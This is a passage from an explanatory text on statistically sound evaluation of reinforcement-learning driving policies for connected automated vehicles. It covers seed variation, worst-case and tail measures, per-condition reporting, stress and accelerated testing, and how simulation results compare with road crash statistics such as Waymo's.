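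Further runs support the result on Hard. Tetteh and Fleming trained ten seeds with each of two other sets of descriptions for CLIP, and the catastrophe rates were 22.2% and 20.4%, close to the original 19.4%. But all these comparisons use the same ten baseline runs, one of which had a rate of 60%. If those ten were unlucky, the comparisons overstate the advantage of every version of the new method. Retraining the baseline would be more informative than testing another version of the bonus.

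Part of the improvement may also come from cars that hardly drive. On Hard, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% of the baseline's, and most of these came from two training seeds. Without such episodes, the catastrophe rates would be 27.2% for the new method and 33.3% for the baseline, and the difference would shrink from 12.2 to 6.1 points. This is only a rough check, because a car may stay still in the situations where driving would be most dangerous.

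### An earlier paper on the same method

The June paper reached different conclusions about almost the same method. Its subtitle calls the method "anticipatory" because CLIP was supposed to detect danger before a collision and raise the weight of the cost early. The catastrophe rate on Medium fell from 41% to 26% (interval for the change: −26 to −5 points), while Hard showed almost no change. In September, the improvement was on Hard rather than Medium.

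*Seeing Before Colliding* attributes its pattern to merging traffic on Medium, which gave CLIP several steps of warning, and to the cost weight on Hard, which settled at unsuitable values. Both explanations sound plausible, but the later results reversed the pattern. The June paper also gives its sample on Medium as 100 episodes per method, which came from only five training runs each.

The policies and the test procedure both changed between the papers, so nobody can tell which change caused the difference in results. In September, Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and restarted the simulator for each episode, ran 50 episodes per policy instead of 20, and used more seeds on Hard.

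Tetteh and Fleming directly tested whether the CLIP signals anticipate contact on the racing track. For each signal, they measured how well a high value predicted contact within the next 1 to 40 steps, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the signals tended to be lower before a contact than at other times. Removing CLIP's contribution to the cost weight changed that weight by less than 0.0004 in every run. They did not measure warning times in MetaDrive, so the cause of the improvement on Hard remains unknown.

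### Pairing runs by training seed

If two methods use the same training seeds, the evaluator can compare them seed by seed. On Hard, the new method had a lower catastrophe rate for nine of the ten seeds, but this is less convincing than it sounds. A paired permutation test swaps the labels within each pair, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Of these, 70 are at least as extreme as the observed result, so the p-value is 0.068, which is weaker evidence than the 0.025 from the unpaired test.

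Pairing scores by seed helps only if a seed that is good for one method tends to be good for the other. Here the correlation between the two methods' scores was −0.29. Two runs with the same seed may start from the same weights, but the different rewards soon lead to different actions and experience. The evaluator should choose between a paired and an unpaired test before seeing the scores, since picking the smaller p-value afterwards makes false alarms more likely.

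Pairing worked better in the MOVER study, where every run started from the same trained planner and the simulator conditions were also paired. These are the driving scores on the 220 routes:

| Training seed | Equal weights | Learned weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.25 | 96.61 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 95.48 | 95.83 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 96.02 | 97.12 | 1.10 |
| Mean | 95.92 | 96.52 | 0.60 |

The two methods' scores have a correlation of about 0.76, so pairing them reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.44 to 0.25 points. But three pairs provide so little information about the spread that the t factor is 4.3, compared with 2.8 for the unpaired calculation. The paired 95% interval, from −0.47 to 1.67, is therefore only slightly narrower than the unpaired one. Li and colleagues describe the gain as consistent in sign but not statistically resolved. Even if all three pairs favour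 the same method, a two-sided sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

They reach the same conclusion about collisions, which they compared in a separate test on recorded traffic. The planner proposed a path for the next three seconds, and a program checked whether that path would hit anything, but the car never drove it. In 15,357 checks, the version with learned weights had 18 collisions, and two versions with equal weights had 29 and 31. The p-values for comparing these two versions with the learned-weight version were 0.14 and 0.09, respectively.

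Those calculations treat all collisions as independent, but one proposed path can count as a collision at one, two and three seconds, so the evidence is weaker than calculated. The researchers also trained each version only once for this test, which means the p-values compare particular policies rather than training methods.

### Comparing methods that train several CAVs

CAVs that learn together belong to one training run, whether they share a network or each have their own. Because their experience is linked, a run with ten CAVs contributes one score to the comparison.

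Testing only CAVs from the same training run can miss a weakness. Joint training can settle on different conventions, so cars from the north may go first at a junction in one run and cars from the east in another. If cars from the two runs meet, both may go or both may wait. This could happen on real roads if two companies trained their cars separately with the same method.

To check for this, the evaluator can mix CAVs from different training runs in the same traffic. With five runs, there are five tests in which all the CAVs come from one run and ten that pair CAVs from two runs. Suppose one method succeeds in 98% of single-run episodes and 80% of mixed ones, while another succeeds in 95% and 94%. The first method is better for a fleet that always uses one policy, but the second is better when fleets with different policies share the road.

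The ten mixed pairings are not independent, because each policy appears in four of them. To compute an interval for the average, the evaluator resamples the five training runs and recalculates the average over the pairings between different runs in the new sample.

The evaluator needs a similar check for human drivers, because the self-play policies of Distelzweig and colleagues drove much less safely among unfamiliar IDM drivers. A comparison in CAV-only traffic, like the one at Xu and Alrifaee's junction, cannot reveal such a drop in safety. For mixed traffic, the evaluator compares the methods at several CAV penetration rates, using the same human-driver models for both.

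### When more training runs are too expensive

The computing time needed to compare two methods depends on the task and on the size of the difference that matters. On MetaDrive Hard, a baseline run took 4.7 hours on one graphics card and a run with the new method took 5.8 hours. Ten of each would take 105 hours, or less than five days on a single card, so the common objection that few research groups have the computing power for ten training runs per method does not apply to every task.

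Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. With the variation seen on Hard, an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12 points takes about 14 runs per method, or 147 hours. For a reduction of 6 points, it takes about 55 runs per method, or nearly 580 hours. The objection is therefore reasonable for small improvements, but three runs are still too few.

Research groups can often use more seeds per method, without adding runs, by comparing fewer methods. The main experiment on the racing track used 99 runs to test 11 methods on three levels with three seeds each. With three seeds per method, no comparison between two methods on one level can give a two-sided p-value below 0.10. The same number of runs would have allowed 11 seeds for each of three methods on each level.

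A well-tested baseline also saves runs if several new methods share it. Comparing three runs of a new method with ten of the baseline estimates the difference almost as precisely as comparing five with five. The smallest possible one-sided p-value for three runs against ten is 1/286. The drawback, as seen on Hard, is that an unlucky set of baseline runs would make every new method look better than it is.

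Starting every run from the same trained network, as Li and colleagues did, can reduce the amount of training needed and the variation between seeds. However, the conclusion then applies to improving that network and may not hold for training from scratch.

Research groups can also combine their results if they publish the score of every run and use the same settings and test episodes. Suppose three groups each train both methods with three seeds. Each group's six runs can be divided between the two methods in 20 ways, so a permutation test that swaps labels only within each group has 20³ = 8,000 possible divisions. Its smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/8,000, compared with 1/20 for a single group.

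## What averages hide and what to report beside them

Suppose an evaluator trains five policies with each of two methods and tests every policy in enough episodes that chance hardly affects its score. Each policy from method A succeeds in 95% of episodes. Four policies from method B succeed in 99%, and the fifth in 79%. Both methods average 95%, but B's fifth policy fails about four times as often as any policy from A.

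Papers often report the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. For B this is 95 ± 8.9%, or 86% to 104%, although scores can't exceed 100% and none of B's policies scored between 80% and 98%. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) point out that training scores often cluster near the starting level and near the final level. They consider the standard deviation unsuitable for such scores.

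### Summaries that resist outliers

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With five scores, this removes the highest and lowest, so it excludes B's worst policy, the one most important to find in a safety evaluation. B's remaining three scores are all 99%, so its interquartile mean is 99%, compared with 95% for A.

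Agarwal and colleagues designed this measure for benchmarks such as a set of 26 Atari video games, on which researchers usually train each algorithm only three to ten times per game. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, but they have no upper limit. On one game, two algorithms scored above 50. A score of 50 on one of 55 games raises the overall mean by 0.9, which is almost the difference between random play and an average human. Dropping the highest scores prevents this. Driving success rates, however, can't exceed 100%, so when most policies are good, nearly all the outliers are bad ones.

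A second tool, the performance profile, keeps every run. It is a graph of the share of runs that score above a level τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (number of runs)

At τ = 90%, A's profile is at 100% and B's is at 80%. At τ = 97%, A's falls to 0% while B's stays at 80%. The area under each curve equals the mean, so both areas are 95% even though the curves have different shapes. Performance profiles are useful for driving tests because they show the bad policy.

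Agarwal and colleagues also recommend bootstrap intervals. For B's interquartile mean, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 99%, because some resampled sets contain the bad policy several times. With more seeds, the interval may no longer reflect the bad policies. If 18 of 20 policies score 99% and two score 79%, both ends of the interval are 99%, because a resampled set needs at least six bad scores to change the result, which happens only about 1% of the time.

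As with the MetaDrive scores, the intervals in the Atari benchmark were reliable with ten runs but too narrow with three. The program resamples each game's runs separately because each game has its own training runs. In a driving test, the same policy usually drives in all the conditions, so the program has to resample whole policies, keeping each policy's scores together.

Two of the other measures that Agarwal and colleagues propose give very different impressions of B. The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. It is 80% in B's favour because it ignores the size of the differences. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target γ:

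gap = average of max(γ − score, 0)

With a target of 90%, the gap is 0 for A and 2.2 percentage points for B. Agarwal and colleagues normally set the target at human level, but a required success rate works just as well.

These tools still help when a benchmark has many tasks and few runs per task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends them but adds that evaluators of safety-critical tasks should also report the worst case and the tail of bad outcomes.

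### Measuring the worst results

The simplest such measure is the score of the worst seed. A low quantile, such as the 10% quantile, is the score that one tenth of policies fall below. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of the results. Chan and colleagues define it as

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

where VaR_α(X) is the α-quantile of the scores. With few or tied scores, it is easier to sort them and average the lowest αS of the S scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines CVaR for costs, where high values are bad, so it averages the upper tail instead. An evaluator therefore needs to state which end of the scale is bad.

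The last measure is the share of seeds below a required level c:

share below c = (number of seeds with a score below c) / S

| Summary of five seeds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95% | 95% |
| Interquartile mean | 95% | 99% |
| Interquartile range | 0 points | 0 points |
| Worst seed | 95% | 79% |
| 10% quantile, interpolated | 95% | 87% |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 (worst two seeds) | 95% | 89% |
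| Seeds below 90% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Seeds below 97% | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The interquartile range, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, is zero for both methods. Chan and colleagues use it to measure spread and add CVaR because the range ignores the tails. In their tests on simulated robots and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median scores were not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the interquartile range to compare training runs and CVaR to compare repeated tests of a fixed policy. The interquartile range of B's final scores would not reveal the bad policy.

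Changing the required level can reverse the ranking, as the last two rows of the table show, so the evaluator has to set it before the test. Which method is better also depends on how people will use it. A company that tests every policy and discards the bad ones would prefer B, since four of its five policies reach 99%. If the company retrains often and puts each new policy on the road after only a brief check, A is the safer choice.

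Five seeds give a poor estimate of the tail. With one bad seed in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of bad seeds is 0.5% to 72%. For A, which had no bad seeds, it is 0% to 52%, so these runs cannot show that A produces fewer bad policies than B. With five seeds, CVaR for the worst 20% is the score of the worst seed. Averaging five policies from the worst tenth takes 50 training runs.

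The worst seed's score tends to fall as the number of seeds grows, because a larger study is more likely to include a rare failure. Comparing the worst of five seeds with the worst of 20 therefore penalises the more thorough study. The lowest score is also often partly due to bad luck in testing, and retesting that policy on new episodes shows how much.

### Results for each traffic condition

An average over test conditions usually weights them equally, although real traffic rarely has that mix. The evaluation in Fan's 14-junction study covered 20 combinations of junction layout and penetration rate. Cutting traffic by a quarter lowered the average collision rate from 1.51% to 1.13%, but the rate rose in seven of the 20 combinations. Six of these seven had a penetration rate of 60% or 80%. At a penetration rate of 20%, with only four junctions without traffic lights, the collision rate barely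 fell, from 3.14% to 3.06%.

Fan also replaced all left turns with straight-ahead driving, at the original traffic volume. The average collision rate fell from 1.51% to 1.25%. In the layout with ten junctions that had no lights, however, it rose at all four penetration rates, from an average of 1.02% to 1.68%. Four increases in the same layout are more convincing than one, but they could still be chance. If every change were a coin toss, at least one of the five layouts would show four increases 28% of the time.

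Robust averages can also hide a dangerous condition. Fan and colleagues recorded a collision rate of 8.42% in the stress test with abrupt human manoeuvres, one of ten traffic conditions. The other nine had rates below 0.36%. The mean of the ten rates is 0.99%, but the interquartile mean is only 0.18% because it excludes the stress test.

An average that includes easy conditions can overstate performance in mixed traffic. Fang and colleagues tested their system, CoopDistill, at a junction with penetration rates of 25, 50, 75 and 100%, using 120 episodes for each. CoopDistill succeeded in 89.0% of all episodes, compared with 86.9% for the planner it builds on. Both systems succeeded in every episode at 100% penetration. At the other three rates, where traffic was mixed, their average success rates were 85.3% and 82.5%.

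Teng and colleagues report their merging results separately for light, medium and heavy traffic. In heavy traffic, their method cut crashes by 56% compared with the best of the other methods and raised the success rate from 18.67% to 31.00%. An average over all three densities could hide the fact that more than two thirds of the drives in heavy traffic still failed to merge.

Separate results are less reliable because each one rests on fewer episodes. Fang and colleagues divided their junction scenes into three groups by how strongly the vehicles' routes interacted. In the group with strong interaction, the success rate was 62.5% without extra training on difficult scenes and 93.8% with it. These percentages match 10 and 15 successes in 16 episodes. If the extra training made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about 8% of the time. The gains in the three groups average 17 percentage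 points, but a different comparison of the same two training methods at the junction found an overall gain of only two points. The improvement may be real, but its size is uncertain.

Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments*, trained a program to control traffic lights and assign lanes at a junction. They ran 20 simulations at each of six penetration rates. They report the reward and violation counts as means with standard deviations.

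| Penetration rate | Reward | Mean total delay | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −344 ± 287 | 3,381 s | 5,540 ± 1,179 |
| 20% | −384 ± 414 | 2,931 s | 5,025 ± 1,237 |
| 40% | −472 ± 366 | 3,207 s | 4,817 ± 1,570 |
| 60% | −342 ± 202 | 3,088 s | 4,931 ± 804 |
| 80% | −425 ± 321 | 3,172 s | 4,990 ± 1,177 |
| 100% | −414 ± 374 | 3,307 s | 5,417 ± 1,010 |

The mean number of safety violations was lowest at 40%, but the reward was worst at that rate, and the number of violations varied about twice as much between simulations as it did at 60%. Delay was shortest at 20%. An average over all six rates would hide these differences.

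Sekar and Nezamoddini attribute the poor reward at 40% to a transitional stage with too few CAVs to coordinate the traffic, and they see 60% as a critical density. The data are too noisy to support either claim. The rewards at 40% and 60% differ by 130, with a standard error of 93, and the violations differ by 114, with a standard error of 394, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

### Averages over vehicles and time

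Two controllers can have the same average number of emergency braking events but very different risks. Suppose each drives 200 episodes and has 60 events, or 0.3 per episode. The first has one event in each of 60 episodes, while the second has 15 in each of four episodes. Fifteen cars braking hard in the same episode suggests a chain reaction that could end in a pile-up.

Applying CVaR to episodes shows the difference. In the worst 5% of episodes (ten here), the first controller averages one event per episode and the second averages six. The evaluator should also report the highest count in a single episode. CVaR is less useful for outcomes with only two values, because a policy that fails in 5% of episodes always has a success rate of zero in its worst 5%.

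Averaging over all vehicles can hide risk that moves from one group to another. Suppose half of the vehicles are CAVs and half have human drivers, and each group has ten emergency braking events per 1,000 vehicles. A new policy lowers the CAVs' rate to two but raises the human drivers' rate to 14. The overall rate falls from ten to eight, so the evaluator needs to report the two groups separately to show the increase among human drivers.

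Averaging over time hides short emergencies. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² for one second in a ten-minute drive adds only 0.013 m/s² to its average deceleration. The peak deceleration and the shortest time to collision in each episode are more informative. Means over completed trips leave out the vehicles that got stuck.

### Single weighted scores

A composite score is a weighted sum of several measures. The weights affect the ranking of two policies only when one does better on some measures and worse on others. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) compares three learning algorithms. PPO had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions and other failures, so it would rank first under any sensible weights. Double DQN collided less often than DQN but succeeded slightly less often, so the order of those two would depend on the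 weights.

Suppose policy P succeeds in 98% of episodes and collides in 0.4%, while policy Q succeeds in 94% and collides in 0.1%. If the score is the success rate minus w times the collision rate, the policies tie when

98 − 0.4w = 94 − 0.1w, so w = 13.3

P scores one point higher than Q with a weight of 10, but Q scores two points higher than P with a weight of 20. The weight depends on a judgement about how many successful drives are worth one collision, and readers who see only the final score cannot apply their own judgement.

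Sekar and Nezamoddini use a weighted sum of delay, unfairness between CAVs and human drivers, and safety. The safety part is itself a weighted sum:

S = α·(red-light violations) + β·(time-to-collision conflicts) + δ·(hard braking events)

If a score weights red-light violations and hard brakes equally, two violations and ten hard brakes give the same score as ten violations and two hard brakes. A change to the traffic lights could therefore make drivers run red lights instead of braking hard without changing the score.

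The researchers also let an automatic search choose the weights for delay, fairness and safety. The search looked for settings with a high reward, but that reward includes the weighted penalties. Smaller weights could therefore raise it without any change in the traffic, unless the researchers normalised the reward in a way that prevented this. An evaluator should fix the weights of a published score before training and leave them out of any tuning.

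A better approach is to set a safety limit first and rank only the methods that meet it. In Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark of simulated robots, the winner of a task is the method with the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25 per episode. Once the average cost reaches that limit, extra reward can't offset a collision. But because the limit applies to an average, a policy with a cost of 20 in each of 127 episodes and 600 in one more still passes, with an average of 24.5. The evaluator can catch such policies by also limiting the share of episodes with a very high cost.

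### A model results table

Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, advise researchers to publish the results of all their runs. The table below shows one way to do this for a single method, using invented numbers.

Each row covers 500 test episodes with 40 vehicles each. An episode succeeds if every vehicle arrives in time without a collision. The braking columns count every vehicle that brakes harder than 5 m/s², regardless of what controls it. The evaluator trained five policies and tested the last saved version of each in all three conditions. Before training, the evaluator set a requirement for every condition of at least 95% success and collisions in at most 1% of episodes.

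| Condition | Training seed | Success | Collision | Timeout | Emergency braking events | Most events in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% CAVs, no message loss | 1 | 492 | 1 | 7 | 41 | 2 |
| | 2 | 489 | 2 | 9 | 46 | 3 |
| | 3 | 494 | 1 | 5 | 38 | 2 |
| | 4 | 490 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| | 5 | 491 | 2 | 7 | 44 | 3 |
| | **All** | **2,456** | **6** | **38** | **204** | **3** |
| 20% CAVs, no message loss | 1 | 481 | 3 | 16 | 58 | 3 |
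| | 2 | 478 | 4 | 18 | 63 | 4 |
| | 3 | 484 | 3 | 13 | 55 | 3 |
| | 4 | 402 | 1 | 97 | 12 | 1 |
| | 5 | 480 | 4 | 16 | 61 | 3 |
| | **All** | **2,325** | **15** | **160** | **249** | **4** |
| 50% CAVs, 30% message loss | 1 | 487 | 3 | 10 | 52 | 3 |
| | 2 | 455 | 31 | 14 | 49 | 14 |
| | 3 | 490 | 2 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| | 4 | 486 | 1 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| | 5 | 485 | 4 | 11 | 55 | 3 |
| | **All** | **2,403** | **41** | **56** | **247** | **14** |

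An evaluator presenting this table to colleagues could read it like this:

Over all 7,500 episodes, the success rate is 95.8% and the collision rate is 0.8%, but these averages hide large differences between seeds. With half the vehicles connected and no message loss, all five policies perform similarly, succeeding in about 98% of episodes. With 20% CAVs, seed 4 succeeds in only 80%. It also has the fewest collisions and the least hard braking, because it waits until time runs out, so it would look like the best policy if judged by braking alone. With message loss, seed 2 collides in 31 episodes, which is half of all the collisions in the table. Its total of 49 braking events is normal, but 14 of them happened in one episode. Seed 2 performed well without message loss, so the first test did not reveal this problem. At least four of the five policies meet the requirement in each condition,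 but only seeds 1, 3 and 5 meet it in all three. With only five policies, the true share that would do so could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Seed 5 passes narrowly, since it had four collisions in 500 episodes with message loss and its true rate there could be as high as 2%. Before anyone changes the method, we should watch the recordings of seed 2's collisions and seed 4's timeouts, then test both policies again in new traffic. We also need more training runs to find out how often such policies occur.

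The seed numbers have to refer to the same policies in every block. If the evaluator sorted each block from best to worst without the seed numbers, readers couldn't tell that two different policies had failed, or that only three had passed everywhere. The interquartile means would also hide both problems. With 20% CAVs, the interquartile mean of the success rate is 95.9%, above the required level, while the ordinary mean is 93.0%. With message loss, the interquartile mean of the collision rate is 0.6%, and the ordinary mean is 1.6%.

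## From simulation scores to claims about road safety

Simulated tests usually report collisions per hundred or thousand drives, while road statistics count crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless taxis with human drivers for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Suppose a car passes through one junction per mile, each like the one Fan and colleagues simulated. The 0.10% of vehicles that collided in their main test would then correspond to 1,000 collisions per million miles, about 250 times the human rate.

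This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the simulated junction is busy and has no traffic lights, and police records leave out many minor crashes. But even a perfect score in that test could not have shown human-level safety. By the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, showing it would take about 740,000 crossings without a collision, or 8,200 episodes with 90 vehicles each. Crashes with a serious injury are rarer, at 0.21 per million miles for human drivers in one comparison, so showing a rate that low would take 160,000 episodes. Computers can simulate that many episodes, but making the simulated traffic realistic enough for the result to apply to roads is harder.

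### How many miles a road test needs

The best-known estimate of how far a driverless fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), published before any such fleet had a large crash record. US traffic caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars, because small differences are hard to distinguish from chance.

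Claims about more common types of crash can be tested with far less driving. About 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash are enough to show a rate below 0.21 per million miles. All these figures apply only if the driving software stays the same. If a developer retrains the policy halfway through, the earlier miles were driven by a different policy.

### Crash records of operating fleets

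Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The table compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
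| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS study, 2021–2024) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The exact 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the row does not answer Kalra and Paddock's question, because it combines deaths with serious injuries. They also used a national death rate, while Waymo's human benchmark covers local streets and excludes freeways.

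The size of the reduction depends on how researchers count crashes. Drivers leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They classed 22% as definite or possible police reports, so counting all 736 would have given a total more than four times as high.

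An overall reduction can also hide differences between places. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction in the IIHS study ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than human drivers' rate, but the sample was small. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

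Crash types matter to anyone who counts emergency braking. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In Waymo's own data, rear-end crashes account for 88 of about 180 injury crashes and were 48% below the human benchmark, while injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96% below it. A car has less control over the driver behind it than over its own path. Sudden braking may also cause some of these rear-end crashes, but testing this would require matching the crashes with braking records.

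Comparing a simulation with road statistics requires matching units. The United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. This is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. If a simulation counts the share of vehicles that collide, the comparable figure is 3.3. With 1.9, a policy as safe as human drivers would look about 1.7 times as dangerous.

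Waymo's record shows that a complete driving system can be much safer than human drivers on the streets it serves, but it is weak evidence about a policy other researchers trained in SUMO. The record covers the sensors, maps, driving software and company procedures together, over several years of software releases, so it does not show how much reinforcement learning or radio messages contributed. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

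### Deliberately difficult tests

Simulations of ordinary traffic contain few dangerous situations, so a policy may get little practice with them. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that abrupt manoeuvres by other drivers leave these situations under-explored in training. A stress test creates them on purpose.

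Fan and colleagues tested one fixed policy in ten conditions. These seven show how its collision rate changed:

| Condition | Collision rate | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.000% | 21.9 s |
| 25% CAVs | 0.000% | 23.7 s |
| 75% CAVs | 0.267% | 18.2 s |
| Mostly hesitant human drivers | 0.178% | 23.8 s |
| Mostly aggressive human drivers | 0.356% | 19.7 s |
| High demand | 0.099% | 44.7 s |
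| High demand, aggressive drivers and abrupt manoeuvres | 8.420% | 43.1 s |

In the last condition, 70% of the human drivers were aggressive. Every 12 to 22 seconds, one human-driven car also did something unexpected, such as accelerating suddenly, braking hard or forcing a lane change. This could invalidate the policy's prediction for that car just after a CAV had acted on it.

The measured collision rate is 18 times the rate of about 0.46% that would be expected if the effects of high demand and aggressive drivers simply added up. But none of the other conditions included the abrupt manoeuvres, so the results do not show whether those manoeuvres are dangerous by themselves or mainly in dense, aggressive traffic. Fan and colleagues tested roughly four of the eight possible combinations of high demand, aggressive drivers and abrupt manoeuvres. Testing the other four would help distinguish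 between these explanations.

The mean crossing time gave no warning of the danger, since it was slightly shorter than with high demand alone.

Some collisions in a stress test may be unavoidable, such as when a car cuts in two metres ahead and then brakes. To find them, the evaluator can run the same scenarios with a model of an attentive driver in place of the policy. If the driver model avoids a collision that the policy did not, this points to a weakness in the policy. The scenario may be too hard to be informative if both collide.

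Developers can also include sudden events in training. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the car maker Xiaomi, describes a policy trained in traffic built from recorded drives. Each vehicle that starts ahead of the learning car has a 3% chance of being marked as a possible emergency braker. Five times a second, a marked vehicle has a 5% chance of starting to brake, and once it does, it slows at up to 10 m/s² until it stops. Almost every marked vehicle therefore brakes within the 22-second drive. With one car ahead, the policy meets an emergency stop about once every 12 minutes of simulated driving, far more often than a driver does on the road.

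The published scores do not show whether this practice helped. In one comparison, He and colleagues switched off the sudden braking and two other disturbances, and the average score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 92.3 to 93.1 out of 100. But the benchmark moves other cars by IDM or by replaying recordings, so it contains few emergency stops. A suitable test would force the lead car to brake with decelerations and timings that differ from those in training. If they were the same, a policy could pass by learning only the pattern of that one braking routine.

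### Accelerated testing

A stress test shows how a policy can fail, but its collision rate does not predict the rate on ordinary roads. Suppose the collision rate was 0.10% outside conditions like those in the combined test. The overall rate would be 0.18% if those conditions made up 1% of traffic, and 0.93% if they made up 10%.

Accelerated testing applies this kind of weighting to individual drives. The evaluator makes dangerous events frequent in the simulation, then gives each resulting crash a small weight to reflect how rare the event is on the road. The method, known as importance sampling, estimates the natural crash rate as

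p̂ = (1/n) · Σ Iᵢ · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of test drives and xᵢ is the traffic situation in drive i. Iᵢ is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The probability of the situation is f(xᵢ) in natural traffic and g(xᵢ) in the test.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one of every 10,000 natural drives, and the policy crashes in 2% of those drives and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is two per million drives. An ordinary simulation would need 50 million drives to record 100 crashes. In the accelerated test, the car ahead brakes hard in half of 10,000 drives, which also gives about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

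100 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000002

or two per million. The test needs 5,000 times fewer drives for about the same precision, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4 per million.

That interval covers only chance variation in the test. If hard braking actually happens in one of every 1,000 drives, the true crash rate is 20 per million, and the estimate is ten times too low. More simulated drives would narrow the interval but not correct this error. The evaluator therefore needs recorded traffic to estimate how often such events happen on real roads, and should repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible frequencies. Recordings of human traffic may still give the wrong frequencies if people drive differently around CAVs.

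Accelerated testing can also miss failures that the evaluator did not expect. The 5,000 drives without hard braking each have a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would add 200 per million to the estimate, a hundred times the original figure. Even if none of them ends in a crash, the crash rate in ordinary drives could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 600 per million. The test therefore gives a precise rate only for crashes caused by hard braking.

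Reweighting can change which policy looks safer, as it did for the two driving rules that Cao and colleagues compared. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) sped up evaluation much more by training the surrounding cars to create dangerous situations. They found this 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic.

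### What simulation leaves out

Most of the simulated policies described so far receive exact positions and speeds, while a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. He et al. first trained a policy with exact data and then trained a second system to copy its driving from camera images alone. On a difficult benchmark, the first scored 55.6 and the second 51.5. Part of the drop may come from imperfect copying, so the difference is only a rough indication of how much sensor errors lower the score.

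Benchmarks may also leave out traffic rules. In another experiment, He and colleagues added a reward for obeying red lights. In 3.88% of scenes, the original policy ran a red light when the recorded human driver did not. The added reward reduced this to 2.03%. The benchmark score also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points in all six test settings, because the benchmark doesn't count red-light violations. A developer choosing between the two policies by score would have picked the one that ran more red lights.

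Simulated radio faults are simpler than real ones. Fan and colleagues modelled communication in steps of a tenth of a second and left hardware tests and recorded radio data for future work. Tests with small vehicles, such as those by Smith and colleagues, use real transmitters, but the delays can be much shorter than in real vehicle networks.

Human drivers and pedestrians can react to a CAV in ways that a driver model does not include. For example, drivers might learn that a cautious car always yields and begin to cut in front of it. The evaluator can vary the driver models to see how much such behaviour would matter, but only observation on roads can show how common it is.

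A crash can also continue after a simulated episode would end. Teoh and colleagues describe a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The car then dragged the pedestrian, probably causing further injuries. Public confidence fell and Cruise's driverless programme shut down. A simulation that stops at the first contact would record one collision and miss the dragging, so a safety test also has to check what the car does after an impact.

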